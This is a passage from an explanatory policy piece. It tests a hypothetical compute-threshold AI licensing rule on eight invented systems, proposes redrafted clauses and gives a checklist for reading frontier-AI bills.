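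A limit of 1% of the original compute per patch would stop most large training runs from passing as repairs. For the model in the example, that is 10^24 FLOP, or about 67 billion tokens if the model has 2.5 trillion parameters. Teaching a model to refuse a type of request should rarely take that much training. The developer should still report each patch separately, because ten patches of 1% in a year would suggest either that the model is badly flawed or that the developer is using the exception for something other than repairs.

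## One licensing rule applied to eight systems

A licensing rule can look complete until someone applies it to particular systems. The rule below is a teaching example that nobody has proposed:

1. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP carries no duty. From 10^25 up to 10^26 FLOP, the developer must register the model and evaluate it for dangerous abilities. From 10^26 FLOP, the developer needs a training licence.
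2. These duties begin on 1 January 2028.
3. A system first released before 1 July 2027 is a legacy system. Its developer must register it but has no other duty.
4. The exemption ends on 31 December 2029, or earlier if the compute added to the system reaches one third of the original.

The two thresholds are the EU's and California's. The cut-off comes six months before commencement to limit the rush of early releases. The one-third test comes from the European Commission's guidelines, but here it also applies to the original developer.

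The eight systems are invented too. The calculations use the same chips as before, which sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second and cost $2 an hour.

### A 2024 model, with and without changes

A developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, released it in 2024 and hasn't changed it since. The model is in the middle class and came out before the cut-off, so it is a legacy system. The developer registers it in January 2028 but doesn't have to evaluate it until after 2029. By then the model will be at least five years old, and the developer may well have retired it without testing it under this rule.

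Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the model in 2028 with another 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 5%

One third of the original is 6.7 × 10^24, so the model stays legacy and the developer can still add almost 5.7 × 10^24. The subject of the fine-tuning, whether Portuguese or toxicology, doesn't affect the result.

If the developer instead adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model's training compute rises by 75%. The model loses its exemption 44% of the way through the reinforcement learning, when the added compute reaches 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its final total of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP is still in the middle class, so the developer must evaluate it but doesn't need a licence. The only effect of losing legacy status is to bring the evaluation forward by up to two years.

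Even this result depends on a definition that the rule lacks. Suppose the 1.5 × 10^25 includes generating the model's attempts at each problem, in the same 16 to 12 proportion as in the earlier example. The training alone then takes

1.5 × 10^25 × 12 ÷ 28 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

or 32% of the original. If only the training counts, the model keeps its exemption.

Developers often train a separate reward model to score the attempts. The European Commission lets them leave out the compute used to train it. The sample rule doesn't mention this compute either.

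### A run in progress at commencement

A developer starts a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 June 2027 with 30,000 chips. The run takes 289 days and ends in mid-March 2028. By 1 January it has been going for 214 days and has used

30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (1.85 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

which leaves 7.8 × 10^25 still to do. The model isn't legacy, because nobody has released it.

The developer's duty depends on how a court reads "needs a training licence". If a licence is needed only to start a run, the developer doesn't need one. If only the compute used after commencement counts, the remaining 7.8 × 10^25 falls in the middle class, and the developer must register and evaluate the model. If the whole run counts, the developer has to stop on New Year's Day and apply. A 60-day review would leave about $86 million of chip time unused.

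California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by covering developers whose training runs are unfinished. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it counts the compute that the developer has used or intends to use. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, also covers developers that have only started training.

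Neither law requires permission to train, so legislators did not have to decide whether runs should stop. The EU's transition was equally easy. The European Commission expected developers training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks, and they could keep training in the meantime.

### A model used only inside its company

Another developer finishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in November 2026. The developer's staff use the model for over a year, and the developer first sells access in March 2028.

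The developer released the model after the cut-off, so it isn't a legacy system, and its compute puts it in the top class. But the developer couldn't have applied for a licence in 2026, because the law didn't exist yet. The legislature presumably didn't want either extreme, but a lenient court might decide that the developer has no obligations, since it hasn't trained anything after commencement, and a strict one might decide that it can never lawfully sell the model.

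The meaning of "released" is also uncertain. The European Commission counts a model as on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If this company's staff had used the model in December 2026 to decide customers' refund claims, the model would have been on the market from then on under the Commission's definition, and the sample rule would make it a legacy system.

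A broad definition of release makes the EU Act stricter by extending its duties to internal models. The same definition would make the sample rule more lenient, because that rule exempts models with earlier release dates.

### A distilled model just below the threshold

In 2029 a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A licensed model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, wrote 300 billion of those tokens. Generating them took

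2 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^11) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

so the total is 9.6 × 10^24 with generation and 9 × 10^24 without it. Both figures are below 10^25, and the developer has no duty. If the teacher's own training counts as well, the student needs a licence. The rule doesn't define compute closely enough to settle the matter.

The Commission's guidelines leave out the teacher's training. They also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This creates a loophole, since a developer could publish its teacher's output and count only the student's training. In this example, the loophole would matter once the teacher had written 500 billion tokens, enough to bring the total compute to 10^25.

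New York originally took a different approach. Its 2025 bill treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the National Law Review. The student here would cost

9 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $12.5 million

and so would have met that test. New York dropped the provision in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and adopted a definition almost identical to California's.

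### An open model altered by another company

A company publishes the weights of an 8 × 10^25 FLOP model in 2026. In 2028 an unrelated company downloads a copy and trains it further with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP:

share added: 2.4 ÷ 8 = 30%

new total: (8 + 2.4) × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The added compute is less than one third of the original, so the altered model keeps its exemption under clause 4. But its total compute is now above the licensing threshold in clause 1. The two clauses conflict for any legacy model that began between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^25 brings it to exactly 10^26.

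The fine-tuning test in the California Assembly's *SB 1047* would not have covered this model, because the original was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The current California and New York laws add fine-tuning compute to that of the original run, and Cooley warns that further training could therefore take a model over the threshold.

A small error in estimating the original model's training compute could also change the result, and the second company may have only a rough estimate. If the original model actually took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, one third would be 2.33 × 10^25, and the same alteration would end the exemption.

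Finally, the rule doesn't specify who loses the exemption. Clause 4 refers only to "the system", so it could be read as imposing new duties on the developer of the unchanged model because of a stranger's training run. That would be unfair, since the original developer doesn't control the copy and may not know about it.

### Results under the original wording

The eighth system is a new run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that starts in April 2028. It is as large as the run in progress, but its developer clearly needs a licence before starting.

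| System | Total compute (FLOP) | Class | Released before 1 July 2027? | Legacy? | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged 2024 model | 2 × 10^25 | Middle | Yes | Yes | Register; evaluate after 2029 |
| Same model, 5% fine-tuning | 2.1 × 10^25 | Middle | Yes | Yes | Register; evaluate after 2029 |
| Same model, 75% reinforcement learning | 3.5 × 10^25 | Middle | Yes | Lost during training, if generation counts | Register and evaluate |
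| Run in progress | 3 × 10^26 | Top | No | No | **Unclear:** licence, evaluation or nothing |
| Internal model | 2 × 10^26 | Top | No, unless internal use counts | Probably not | **Unclear:** a licence it can't get, or nothing |
| Distilled model | 9.6 × 10^24 | Bottom | No | No | **Unclear:** nothing, unless the teacher's training counts |
| Altered open model | 1.04 × 10^26 | Top | The original, yes | **Unclear** | Registration or a licence |
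| New run | 3 × 10^26 | Top | No | No | Licence before starting |

### Redrafting the unclear clauses

These five clauses would settle the doubtful cases:

- **Runs.** Nobody may start or continue a training run without a licence if the model's planned total, including compute used before 1 January 2028, is 10^26 FLOP or more. A developer already training on that date may continue until the regulator decides, if it applied by 2 November 2027. This clause doesn't apply to a legacy system while its exemption lasts.
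- **Finished models.** If a model of 10^26 FLOP or more finished training before commencement, its developer must register it, evaluate it and meet every licence condition that a finished model can meet. The same duties apply to a legacy system of that size when its exemption ends.
- **Release.** A developer releases a system when it first offers the system to the public, whether free or for payment. Internal use and private trials are not release.
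- **Counting.** A model's total includes the compute used to generate its training data, even data that the developer later discards or publishes. It doesn't include training the model that generated the data. If a developer deliberately trains a model on the output of one that took 10^26 FLOP or more, both thresholds for the new model are one tenth as high.
- **Changes.** Added compute means all training since 1 July 2027, by anyone, compared with the system's total on that date. Only the altered version loses the exemption, and whoever altered it owes the resulting duties. If further training would take a legacy system from below 10^26 FLOP to that figure or above, the company doing the training needs a licence first.

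The clause on finished models doesn't require the impossible. The European Commission has made a similar allowance for older general-purpose models. Their providers don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if they can't do so for past actions, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each gap.

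The counting clause sets the distilled model's thresholds at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the middle class. At 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, it is 4% below the licensing threshold. A developer that sized the model to stay below the old threshold could do the same with the new one, though it would now have to submit to evaluation.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each column of the next table changes one choice in the redrafted rule. "Start-date cut-off" means that a system is legacy if its training began before 1 July 2027, even if it was released later. In that column, a run under way on that date counts at its planned total, so finishing it does not count as adding compute. The last column removes the middle class, so duties begin at 10^26 FLOP.

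| System | Redrafted rule | Start-date cut-off | No sunset | 10^26 threshold only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged 2024 model | Register; evaluate after 2029 | Same | Register only | No duty |
| 5% fine-tuning | Register; evaluate after 2029 | Same | Register only | No duty |
| 75% reinforcement learning | Register and evaluate | Same | Same | No duty |
| Run in progress | Licence | Register; licence conditions after 2029 | Same | Same |
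| Internal model | Register, evaluate and meet licence conditions | Register; licence conditions after 2029 | Same | Same |
| Distilled model | Register and evaluate | Same | Same | No duty |
| Altered open model | Licence | Same | Same | Same |
| New run | Licence | Same | Same | Same |

Removing the middle class changes the most outcomes, but the start-date cut-off probably matters more. The two models that benefit from the cut-off used a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost six times as much as the four that fall below the higher threshold combined. The run in progress would meet the cut-off by only a month, and its developer could have met it through a token start.

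The sunset matters for models such as Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI still used that model in 2030, the redrafted rule would require it to meet the licence conditions. Without a sunset, xAI could register Grok-3 and keep using it unchanged indefinitely. The sunset seems unimportant in this table because none of the legacy systems was above 10^26 FLOP at the cut-off.

Two changes together can also have a larger effect than either alone. With a start-date cut-off and no sunset, the developer of the run in progress could finish a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model in 2028 and never face any requirement beyond registration, unless someone trained the model much further.

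A single threshold of 10^26 would spare many smaller developers, and it is the figure in California's law. But the legislature's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), warn that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A single threshold would also leave the regulator without a registered figure for the original open model, making it harder to tell when an altered copy needed a licence.

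### A checklist for reading a real bill

1. **Must an official approve anything before training starts?** Under New York's amended act, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying an assessment, according to Cooley. That sounds like a licence, but the developer only has to file and pay.

2. **Does the test apply to the model, the company or both?** Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind it covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The same model could be inside or outside such a law depending on who trained it.

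3. **Which compute counts?** Look for post-training, generated data, discarded attempts and the training of teacher models. If the bill lists only some of them, check whether the others are excluded or left to the regulator.

4. **Who can move the threshold, and in which direction?** The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official increase its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them, which the official might want if smaller runs become dangerous.

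5. **Which event dates a system?** Work out the cheapest way to make that event happen early, such as a short training run or a sale to one friendly customer. Then compare the cost with the cost of a licence.

6. **Can you find every date?** In artificialintelligenceact.eu's amended text of Article 111, the cut-off for most high-risk systems is no longer a calendar date. A reader has to find it in Article 113. Draw a timeline and mark the cut-off, the commencement, the end of any grace period and the day penalties begin.

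7. **What do legacy systems owe, and what ends their exemption?** Check both a system that nobody changes and one that its owner changes often. If neither a date nor a modification test applies, the exemption is permanent.

8. **Who decides what counts as a modification?** The FRONTIER Act leaves the criteria for a "substantial" model modification to a rule due within 180 days. Until that rule exists, a developer can't be sure which updates will trigger new duties. Look also for a way to install safety patches quickly.

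9. **Who can stop a run or a model, and how fast?** Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would prohibit other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. For a licence, check what happens if the regulator misses its deadline.

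10. **Which existing laws would the bill replace?** Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A bill that adds a federal duty may remove a stricter state one.

11. **What happens to systems close to each line?** Try one model 1% below every threshold and another 1% above it, then a release on the day before the cut-off and one on the day after. Include a legacy model that is already above the top threshold, since a missing sunset matters most there.
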